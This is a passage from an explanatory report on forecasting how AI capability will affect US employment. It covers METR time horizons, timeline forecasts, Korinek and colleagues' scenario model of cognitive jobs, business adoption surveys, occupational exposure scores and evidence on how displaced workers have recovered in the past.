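A working year is about 2,000 hours and a working week about 40, so the horizon must double about 5.6 times to grow from a week to a year. If it doubles every 3.6 months from November 2026, it would reach a working year in the summer of 2028. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would do so in early 2030.

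These dates are less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Few people will spend weeks on a test task, so the figures for how long humans take on long tasks are often guesses. In its January update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The 12-hour estimate that surprised Cotra had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Equal multiples of task length may also require unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with each multiple of human time. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30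 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who included the easy range in the trend might have overestimated the speed of later progress, although doublings have become quicker since AI passed it.

The larger problem for a labor forecast is deciding what horizon an employer needs. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs with eight-hour days. It measures task length by how long the work takes people new to the task, who are slower than employees who know the project. The tasks are mostly from software and related fields. They also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to score.

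METR tried to measure some of that harder work in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it.

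Even for software engineers, it is unclear how time horizons translate into employment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used METR's data to predict the arrival of an *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers' work.

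### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues applied a similar method to a much wider range of work. They started with O*NET's 18,786 tasks and kept the 62.6 percent for which an AI model estimated AI could save at least 10 percent of the time. Another model wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long. The paper's data cover 12,078 examples from 6,648 tasks. Five AI models responded to each example, and a person with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the responses from 1 to 9. A grade of 7 or more meant a manager could use the response without edits.

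The researchers wanted to know whether AI progress comes in *crashing waves* or as a *rising tide*. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding within a short time. An accountant might see no useful AI one year and be redundant the next. In a rising tide, success rates improve gradually across tasks of all lengths. The difference depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, which they estimated with the equation

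log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(task length)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For the work tasks, β was −0.27, so making a task ten times longer reduced success from 60 to about 53 percent. For METR's original data, the same researchers estimated a β of −1.08, so the same increase in length would reduce success from 60 to about 34 percent. They therefore concluded that AI progress in ordinary work looks like a rising tide.

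Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for the difference. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data changed β only to −0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would have flattened the curve, but they would explain the whole difference only if the typical error were more than fivefold. Mertens and colleagues think the type of work matters more, because METR's tasks are mostly technical ones with definite answers.

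The test's format may also have flattened the curve. Every example included all the information needed, and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. A person who spends 25 hours on such a task at work probably spends many of them finding files, asking colleagues and revising. The models skipped most of that, so the long tasks in the survey may have been easier than long tasks in an office.

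Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60 to 70 percent. This implies that the length of task they could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. That is a shorter doubling time than in METR's trend because the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, so a small improvement at every length greatly increases the length at which the curve crosses a given success rate. With a steeper slope (β = −1.08), the same yearly gain in log-odds would double the length only about every 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

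If the trend continues, AI is projected to give usable answers to most of these tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030, depending on task length. For answers at least as good as an average worker's, the range is 85 to 96 percent. Near-perfect success at that quality might come by 2035. The arrival date depends heavily on the success rate the condition requires. At the measured pace, AI would reach 90 percent success on 90-minute tasks in 2029 and 95 percent in 2031.

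Mertens and colleagues call the projections an upper bound because spending on computing may not keep growing as it has. A chart by Seb Krier, which EconoTimes describes, supports the concern. Each $1 billion of AI spending bought 6.58 points on a capability index in 2024, but only 0.76 in the third quarter of 2026. But the newest model in the study dates from August 2025, so the projections leave out the rapid progress of 2026. If AI research itself speeds up, the upper bound could be too low.

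### Tasks and whole firms

An AI system might complete every task in a claims department and still be unable to run the department. Someone has to divide up the work, notice that a file has stalled and decide which of two urgent cases comes first. EconoTimes reports that the economist Alex Imas and co-authors treat competence at individual tasks and coordination within firms as separate thresholds. Crossing the first would gradually change wages, prices and who does which work, while leaving the structure of industries mostly intact. If AI agents crossed the second by coordinating with one another well enough, firms could grow in new ways, and Imas and co-authors argue that employment, wages and market concentration might change abruptly.

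*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) makes a related criticism of economists' usual models. These models allow tasks to move from workers to machines but keep the firm's organization fixed, so they can't explain why some firms that adopt AI have removed layers of management.

If this argument is right, a forecast that depends only on task competence could predict a smooth decline in employment and miss a sudden one. A forecaster could add a second condition, such as a group of AI agents being able to run a 30-person claims department for six months with one human manager and no more errors or complaints than before. That condition is difficult to date because METR tests an agent on one self-contained task at a time, and Mertens and colleagues tested single answers. Neither measurement shows how close AI is to a coordination threshold, or whether coordination would improve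 suddenly or as gradually as performance on tasks.

### Arrival dates in late 2026

The earliest prominent dates come from the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measured progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised that estimate to 75 percent. But the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that by April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

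The group changed its forecasts again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, an AI company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

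These milestones would affect employment very differently. The Automated Coder condition is met when a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, but that company might still want to employ engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher could replace the researchers at AI companies, who are too few to affect the national unemployment rate. It matters for jobs mainly because it could lead sooner to AI that can do everyone else's office work.

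Much of the November change came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led Lifland and colleagues to estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. Three months earlier, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance under even their most aggressive model. METR itself estimated a total speedup of about 2, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

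Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the speedup into a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Their main model gave a median of February 2027. Extrapolating AI company employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. All of these dates are later than the release of the current models. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but METR was uncertain about this.

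Other evidence suggests that AI is further from doing whole jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He estimated that the best AI of September 2026 could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent success on METR's scale. The company data implied horizons on real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are gaps of 133-fold and 177-fold. When he compared the same models, the gaps were 33-fold and 41-fold.

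Critics have objected that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Employees may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would make progress look slow. But a test with a different employer supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real work from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

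The following table shows what each forecast refers to. It includes the older survey by Grace and co-authors for comparison.

| Forecast | Capability | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Automated researchers that an AI company would choose over the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
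| Mertens and colleagues | Usable answers to self-contained text tasks | 88–97% success by 2030, if the trend continues |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | The rapid scenario, which includes household robots | 14% chance by the end of 2030 |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and co-authors | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and co-authors | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |

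Some of these dates are compatible. Someone could expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still doubt that robots will fix plumbing by 2030. But some of the spread remains after accounting for differences in wording. If AI surpassed top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, it would presumably no longer fail at 3 to 12 percent of self-contained text tasks in 2030. Mertens and colleagues describe their projected pace as slower than *AI 2027*'s. A labor forecaster therefore has to give some probability to both early and late arrival, and shouldn't pair a date from one row with a capability from another.

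### Calendar years and years after arrival

A forecaster also has to decide how to measure time. One option is to fix the calendar year, as in "unemployment at the end of 2030 if AI meets the condition by the end of 2029". Another is to count from arrival, as in "unemployment two years after AI first meets the condition".

The calendar version suits a government that has to prepare a budget for 2030, and anyone can check the forecast once that year is over. However, "by the end of 2029" includes arrival in 2027 as well as in December 2029, and an earlier arrival leaves more time for layoffs. Suppose two forecasters, Dev and Eva, both expect unemployment to rise by one percentage point a year after arrival. Dev thinks that if AI meets the condition by the deadline, it will do so around the end of 2027, so he adds three points to his forecast for the end of 2030. Eva expects it to arrive just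 before the deadline, so she adds one point.

The two forecasters agree about how the labor market will respond to AI and disagree only about when it will arrive. Their conditional forecasts still differ by two points, which could be mistaken for a disagreement about the response. If they counted from arrival, both would forecast unemployment two points higher after two years. Narrowing the condition to arrival in a single year, such as 2028, would also solve most of the problem.

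Even if a forecast counts time from the AI's arrival, the same AI could have different effects in 2028 and 2040, because by 2040 the workforce will be older and firms will have more experience with AI. Forecasting the change in unemployment relative to a future without that capability only partly solves this problem. Also, if the AI never arrives, the forecast can't be tested.

Someone also has to establish when the capability arrived. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model and doesn't test every model, so the exact date may remain uncertain. If AI improves gradually, as in a "rising tide," there may be no obvious arrival date. If AI takes almost four years to go from 70 to 90 percent success on 90-minute tasks, some employers will start using it well before it reaches 90 percent. A forecast that starts at 90 percent would then miss the earlier job losses or count them as part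 of normal conditions. Forecasters can avoid this by starting the forecast at a lower success rate or including a few years before arrival.

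## From AI capability to demand for workers

Employers may start using AI well before it reaches a forecaster's threshold, or long afterward. An employment forecast therefore needs both a path for AI capability and assumptions about how much employers use AI, how much of the work AI does without a person, and how easily displaced workers move to other jobs. Korinek and colleagues assign a number to each of these assumptions in their model. The mild and severe projections described earlier are their "modest" and "extreme" scenarios, and a third scenario, "substantial", falls between them.

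All five authors work at Anthropic, which sells AI, and Korinek is also at the University of Virginia. Economists including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

### The inputs

The model starts with m, the share of all tasks that AI can affect, weighted by the wages paid for each task. People use AI for a share d of those tasks each time they come up, such as two of every five contract reviews. Multiplying m by d gives the share of all work done with AI. The productivity gain, a, measures how much cheaper AI makes that work. AI does a share ψ (psi) of its work alone and helps a person with the rest. For every task that AI takes over, ρ (rho) new tasks appear for people.

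| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| m, share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| d, share of those for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| m × d, share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| a, as a logarithm (and as extra output for the same cost) | 0.30 (35%) | 0.45 (57%) | 0.80 (123%) |
| ψ, share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
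| ρ, new tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The values for 2030 are assumptions, but some have a basis in data. About half of conversations in Claude's chat product look like automation, which matches the modest scenario. About three quarters of businesses' use of Claude through their own software also looks like automation. The modest value of ρ is similar to what happened from 1987 to 2017, when about one new task appeared for every two that machines took over. In the four decades before that, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation.

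### From tasks to jobs

If all the work in the economy adds up to 100 units, cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs in this model) do 62.4 of them. In the substantial scenario, AI is involved in 12 units by 2030, doing 9 alone and helping a person with the other 3. One new unit of cognitive work appears for every four that AI takes over, so people lose a net 6.75 units.

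People still do 93.25 units, of which 55.65 are cognitive. If the same number of workers is spread evenly over these units, the cognitive share of jobs falls from 62.4 to 59.7 percent. Cognitive occupations lose nearly 11 percent of their tasks but only 4.4 percent of their jobs, because cheaper automated work makes the economy larger and raises demand for the work people still do.

AI's help with the other 3 units also frees some workers. The model assumes that when a task becomes 10 percent cheaper, customers buy about 5 percent more of it. Half of the labor saved therefore goes into doing more of the same task, and the other half becomes available for other work. Combining the two effects gives an approximate formula for the growth of employment outside the cognitive occupations:

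growth in other jobs ≈ (1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d + (1 − σ) × (1 − ψ) × m × d × a

Here σ (sigma) is the response of demand to price, which the authors set at 0.5. For the substantial scenario, the formula gives 6.75 + 0.7, or about 7.4 percent. Cognitive occupations are the larger group, so the same number of workers is a smaller percentage of them, about 4.5 percent. The exact equations give a decline of 4.8 percent since 2024, which would occur if workers could change occupations freely. The simulated decline, which starts in mid-2026 and includes the difficulty of changing occupations, is 3.9 percent.

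The choice of σ matters for anyone who expects AI mainly to assist workers. Published estimates range from below one to above one. If σ is above one, the second term becomes negative because customers buy so much more of the cheaper work that employers need more of the workers AI assists. Some economists who reviewed the draft questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

### Results for 2030

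Here, "2030" means the start of the year, three and a half years after the model's starting point. Changes in pay are relative to a future without AI, in which pay would have grown by nearly 2 percent a year.

| Outcome at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations | 0% | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
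| Pay in all other occupations | 0% | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is 32 percent larger than it would have been without AI, but workers' total income is almost the same, and nearly all of the additional income goes to the owners of capital. Pay rises steeply for electricians and care workers because there are too few of them to meet demand in the larger economy.

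The scenarios differ partly in timing. On the extreme path, AI takes part in 12 percent of all work by about mid-2028, some eighteen months earlier than on the substantial path. If the substantial path is extended beyond 2030, the share reaches 30 percent around mid-2032. A forecaster who accepted the substantial scenario's growth curves could therefore still expect AI to take part in as much work as in the extreme scenario, but two and a half years later.

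The scenarios also differ in how much a given amount of AI reduces the demand for workers, since ψ rises and ρ falls from one to the next. The published results combine this difference with the difference in pace. The model's exact equations can separate them if we ask how far cognitive employment would fall, compared with 2024, if workers could move freely:

| | Modest ψ and ρ | Extreme ψ and ρ |
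|---|---|---|
| Modest m, d and a | −0.8% | −2.3% |
| Extreme m, d and a | −8.6% | −23.4% |

Changing only the pace of AI makes the decline about eleven times as large, and changing only ψ and ρ makes it about three times as large. But if two people agree that AI will take part in 30 percent of all work by 2030, one could expect cognitive employment to fall by 9 percent and the other by 23 percent. That would be a response disagreement, which evidence about AI timelines would not settle.

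Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios, though they say they can't rule any of them out. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults to get inputs for the model. They asked when AI would do each of eight cognitive tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional. Other questions covered adoption, automation, productivity and finding new work. They then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was 4.6 percent unemployment in 2030, and the middle half of results ran from about 4 to 6 percent.

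The answers about capability depended heavily on the question. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, which the researchers convert to 71 percent of cognitive work, or an m of 44 percent. But the median worker in a cognitive occupation expected AI to be able to do tasks that fill only 27 percent of their own working hours. With that figure, m would be about 17 percent, lower than in the modest scenario.

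### Lower pay or fewer jobs

When demand for cognitive workers falls, employers can cut pay, cut jobs or do both. The main version of the model assumes that pay falls each year by half of the remaining gap between its current level and the level that would give full employment in cognitive occupations. If employers still have more workers than they want at current pay after some have quit, they lay off the excess.

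Laid-off workers then have trouble moving to other kinds of work. In normal times, a cognitive worker's search outside cognitive occupations is 17 percent as effective as a search within them, a figure chosen to match the roughly one in seven job-finders who switch between the two groups. It falls to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one. The two lower figures are judgments, because AI hasn't yet displaced enough workers to measure this directly, and past layoffs are the closest evidence. One assumption makes moving easier in the extreme scenario. Employers outside the cognitive occupations advertise half of the additional jobs they need each month, compared with a tenth in the modest scenario.

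The next table shows what happens in the extreme scenario when only the speed of pay adjustment changes.

| Share of the pay gap left after a year | Cognitive pay compared with no AI | Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully flexible pay) | −42.2% | −1.3% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 50% (main version) | −11.5% | −21.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
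| 75% | −2.9% | −25.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| 90% | +2.8% | −28.5% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

The AI is the same in every row, yet unemployment ranges from below its normal 3.8 percent to above 15 percent. With fully flexible pay, unemployment is only 3.1 percent, but office workers earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI. A forecast that reported only the unemployment rate would make this labor market look healthy. The assumption about pay matters much less if AI has a smaller effect. In the substantial scenario, making pay more rigid raises unemployment only from 4.6 to at most 5.2 percent.

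Economists don't agree on this speed. Employers usually reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it, which suggests that around 90 percent of the gap would remain after a year. Pay for new hires moves almost one for one with productivity, which suggests much faster adjustment. Korinek and colleagues chose 50 percent partly because pay has been less rigid after large shocks, as in 2009 and 2020, when nominal pay cuts became common.

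The fully flexible case probably exaggerates the fall in pay. In the model, people must become unemployed before they can change occupation groups, and their decision to quit depends on how easy it is to find a job but not on how much other jobs pay. In that case, pay outside the cognitive occupations is 70 percent above its no-AI level, so many accountants would presumably retrain and leave, which would raise pay for those who stayed.

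The model also keeps everyone in the labor force. A laid-off paralegal can be unemployed or working, but can't retire early or go back to school. If rapid AI progress pushed people out of the labor force, as the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected, some of the people the model counts in its 11.9 percent would not appear in the official unemployment rate.

The other assumption the paper varies is the supply of capital, including the computers that run AI. In the main version, investors provide 3 percent more capital for each 1 percent rise in what they can charge for its use. This is more than five years of saving at historical rates would supply, but the paper notes that investors around the world finance computing equipment and that companies can build it within a year or two. If investors provided only 1 percent more, average pay in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent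 below its no-AI level instead of 9.7 percent above it, because the owners of scarce capital would capture more of the gains. With unlimited capital at an unchanged price, average pay would be 30 percent above that level.

### What the model omits

AI affects only cognitive work in this model, so construction, care and repair jobs are always available to absorb displaced workers. Capable robots would remove some of those jobs too, which is the main reason the projections end in 2030. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) says that robots able to do any human task would probably take more than five years to develop. Less versatile robots could still replace some warehouse workers or drivers sooner. Extending the model into the 2030s would require a separate condition for robotics.

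The model also leaves out falling consumer demand. When people lose their jobs they spend less, so restaurants and shops need fewer workers, and the people they lay off spend less too. This could push unemployment well above 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario but would matter little in the modest one. The model also omits the extra demand from building data centers, which would lower unemployment, and it doesn't include ordinary recessions or financial crises.

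The extreme scenario is conditional on no policy response as well as on fast AI, much as the Congressional Budget Office's baseline is conditional on current law. In practice, governments facing 12 percent unemployment would probably extend benefits, subsidize hiring or restrict some uses of AI, and central banks would probably cut interest rates.

According to Anthropic, some reviewers of the draft thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data.

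### How long adoption takes

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David described the standard example of a long adoption lag, the electrification of US factories. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let factories arrange machines in the order of the work. This change often required a new building, so owners with a usable old one had good reason to wait.

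A 2010 study by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. The average measures how long a technology took to reach a country, not how long firms there took to use it widely. It also includes many poor countries. A forecaster therefore shouldn't simply add 45 years to the arrival date of an AI capability in the United States.

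Current figures for AI adoption depend on who answers and what counts as use. The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of US businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was about 41 percent, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Because large firms are more likely to use AI, weighting firms by employment gives a higher figure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, found that 18 percent of firms used AI, but that those firms accounted for 32 percent of employment.

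Other measures are higher still. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them probably work at firms whose managers would say the firm doesn't use AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, but Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) explains that the underlying figure of 55.9 percent covers only businesses in the payment records of one company, Ramp.

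Changes in wording also break the Census series. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12 percent of the largest firms said yes in September 2025. The Bureau then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 the figure was about 30 percent. Willison reports that since October 19, 2026, after an executive order, the survey has used the term "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". A forecast such as "half of US firms will use AI by 2029" needs to specify the survey question as well as the date.

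Firms' plans have been a reasonable guide to their AI use over short periods. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9 percent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and actual use by the end of June matched that. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it six months later. The autumn figure of 24.6 percent was slightly above that range.

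To compare these figures with the model's assumptions, we can use the odds of use, which are the share of users divided by the share of nonusers. In an S-shaped adoption curve of the kind Korinek and colleagues use, the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount each year.

| What is spreading | Yearly rise in the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories, 1899 to about 1920 | about 0.15 |
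| AI use on the tasks it can affect, modest scenario | 0.23 |
| AI use on the tasks it can affect, substantial scenario | 0.51 |
| AI use on the tasks it can affect, extreme scenario | 0.74 |
| US firms reporting any AI use, November 2025 to early October 2026 | about 0.50 |

Even the modest scenario assumes that AI spreads faster than electric motors did. In that scenario, people would use AI for half of the tasks it can affect by around the end of 2035, compared with late 2030 in the substantial scenario and mid-2029 in the extreme one. US firms have recently been adopting AI at close to the substantial scenario's pace, but the comparison is loose because a firm counts as a user even if only one employee drafts advertisements with AI, and the count doesn't change when the whole marketing department starts. For this reason, Korinek and colleagues started d at only 10 percent, well below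 the share of firms using AI.

Many firms can use AI without using it much. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Most of these firms may be at the stage of the factory that had bought a motor but kept its shafts and belts, using AI without having reorganized their work around it.

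There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. It runs over the internet on computers that offices already own, and a better model can replace an old one overnight. AI agents can also do some of the work of connecting AI to a firm's records, whereas earlier technologies could not help with their own setup. Even the extreme value of d that Korinek and colleagues use is lower than the recent rapid uptake of language models would suggest.

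The pace could be slower because installing software was rarely the hard part. *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), a keynote at the Bank of England, lists several temporary barriers to replacing workers, including unwritten knowledge, customers' trust in people, and the law. An insurer can subscribe to an AI system in an afternoon, but it may need years to record what its senior clerks know and persuade regulators that refusals are fair. Better AI would help more with recording that knowledge than with persuading regulators.

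The adoption lag may also depend on the arrival date. If AI can settle claims in 2027, insurers will have had little time to prepare, and the lag may be long. If it can't until 2035, many insurers will already have digital records and experience with weaker systems, so they could adopt it within months. A forecaster who uses the same lag for both dates may overstate the difference in employment between early and late arrival.

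### Exposure at each stage of capability

Most exposure scores describe AI at one moment, so they go out of date as it improves. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026; first released in 2025) instead scores the same occupations at four stages of capability: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models, and agents that carry out tasks in several steps. Each stage has a release date and a later date when people began to use it widely at work. For agents, these are May 2025 and January 2026.

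The researchers had an AI model split 19,281 O*NET tasks into 99,157 smaller ones. For a tax preparer, "prepare tax returns" became steps such as gathering documents, computing taxable income and talking to the client. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rated every step at every stage. They estimated how much of the time AI could save (A), whether AI could finish the step to a professional standard without a person (B), and whether people keep an advantage because the step needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgment (C). With each rating on a scale from 0 to 100, the exposure score is

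exposure = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

The researchers used the models to produce each of the first two ratings twice, once for what the technology could do and once allowing for cost, regulation and how firms are organized. They kept the more conservative rating.

| Stage | Widely used at work from | Average exposure across occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning before generative AI | – | 12 |
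| Chatbots | March 2023 | 27 |
| Reasoning models | January 2025 | 36 |
| AI agents | January 2026 | 45 |

The share of tasks scoring 50 or more rose from 8 percent with chatbots to 41 percent with agents. From the first stage to the last, exposure rose by about 65 points for computer programmers and 9 for dishwashers. These scores suit a conditional forecast because each is tied to a stage rather than a date. A forecaster could describe a fifth stage, have the models rate the same steps again, and assign probabilities to the stage's possible arrival dates.

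The ratings are judgments by three AI models, and they are more consistent in how they rank occupations than in the level of exposure they assign. OpenAI's model gave the highest average for the first stage and the lowest for agents, while Anthropic's did the reverse. Still, an occupation's change in exposure from the first stage to the last has a correlation of 0.71 with the share of its workers who say they use generative AI. An average score of 45 is more useful for comparing occupations than for measuring how much work AI could do.

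With that caution, the score of 45 suggests that AI might already be able to affect more than the 14 percent of tasks that the model of Korinek and colleagues assumes for mid-2026. Their starting value counts tasks for which people already use Claude substantially, so it partly measures adoption, whereas their values for 2030 come from ratings of what AI could do. Some of the growth in m may therefore reflect the change of measure. The model starts with AI used for 1.4 percent of all work, which would also fit an m of 45 percent and a d of about 3 percent. In that case, AI could already affect far more work than people use it for, and employment in 2030 would depend less on when new capabilities arrive and more on how quickly employers adopt existing ones.

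Dominski and colleagues also compared employment in the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026, across occupations with similar workforces. Occupations whose exposure rose more had no statistically significant loss of total employment or rise in unemployment. But for each additional 12 points of exposure, roughly the gap between office support and computer occupations, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent. Most of the decline was among those without a college degree. In the most exposed quarter of occupations, customer service representatives accounted for 35 percent of the loss of young workers. Unemployment among young people who had worked in these occupations didn't rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer young people rather than laying more off.

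The same comparison for the years before ChatGPT shows no such decline, but the researchers don't claim that AI caused the later one. The drop is only 3 to 5 percent for periods ending in 2025, so the larger figure depends on two quarters of 2026. AI agents were spreading during those quarters, but two quarters are too few to separate the effect of agents from that of anything else that changed early that year.

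## How fast displaced workers found new work in the past

The recent fall in young people's employment seems to come from reduced hiring, so it is little help in forecasting what happens to people who lose jobs they already have. Earlier waves of job loss are more useful, but they involve three speeds that forecasters can easily confuse: how fast displaced workers find new jobs, how fast their earnings recover, and how fast the occupation shrinks. A claims clerk laid off by an insurer in 2030 might find another job within four months and still earn less in 2045 than she would have as a clerk. The forecast "workers will adjust within a few years" could then be true of her job search but false of her earnings. Meanwhile, the number of claims clerks in the country might take twenty years to halve, as older clerks retire and employers don't replace them.

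### Time to a new job

Every two years, the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys people who lost a job they had held for at least three years because their employer closed, moved, cut their position or ran short of work. In January 2024, 66 percent of those who had lost such a job between 2021 and 2023 were working again. In January 2010, only 49 percent of the 6.9 million who had lost one between 2007 and 2009 were working. The 2010 share was lower partly because many of those workers had lost their jobs only months before the survey, but also because they were looking for work just after a deep recession, when few employers were hiring.

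A much older survey found a similar pattern among workers replaced by machines. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, cite a 1933 report by the US Women's Bureau on 78 telephone operators who lost their jobs to mechanical switches. A year later, 51 of them (65 percent) had jobs, 18 at the telephone company again and 33 in other industries, mostly in shops, in offices or at the switchboards of private firms. Many had spent time unemployed and earned less in their new jobs.

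Averages like these hide large differences by age. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites a study that found displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be re-employed than those aged 35 to 44.

### Time to recover earnings

Earnings take far longer to recover. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, used Pennsylvania's administrative records to follow people who left shrinking firms between 1980 and 1986 after working there since at least 1974. In the long term, these workers' annual earnings averaged 25 percent less than they would otherwise have been, an estimate based on similar workers who kept their jobs. The losses began before the workers left, and they were large even for people who found jobs at similar firms.

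The Pennsylvania records have gaps that matter for a forecast. Jacobson and colleagues could not tell a layoff from a resignation, and about 20 percent of the long-serving workers who left never had earnings in the state again. Some may have moved away or retired, and others may have looked for work without success. The 25 percent figure covers only people with some earnings in every year, so it leaves out anyone who never worked again.

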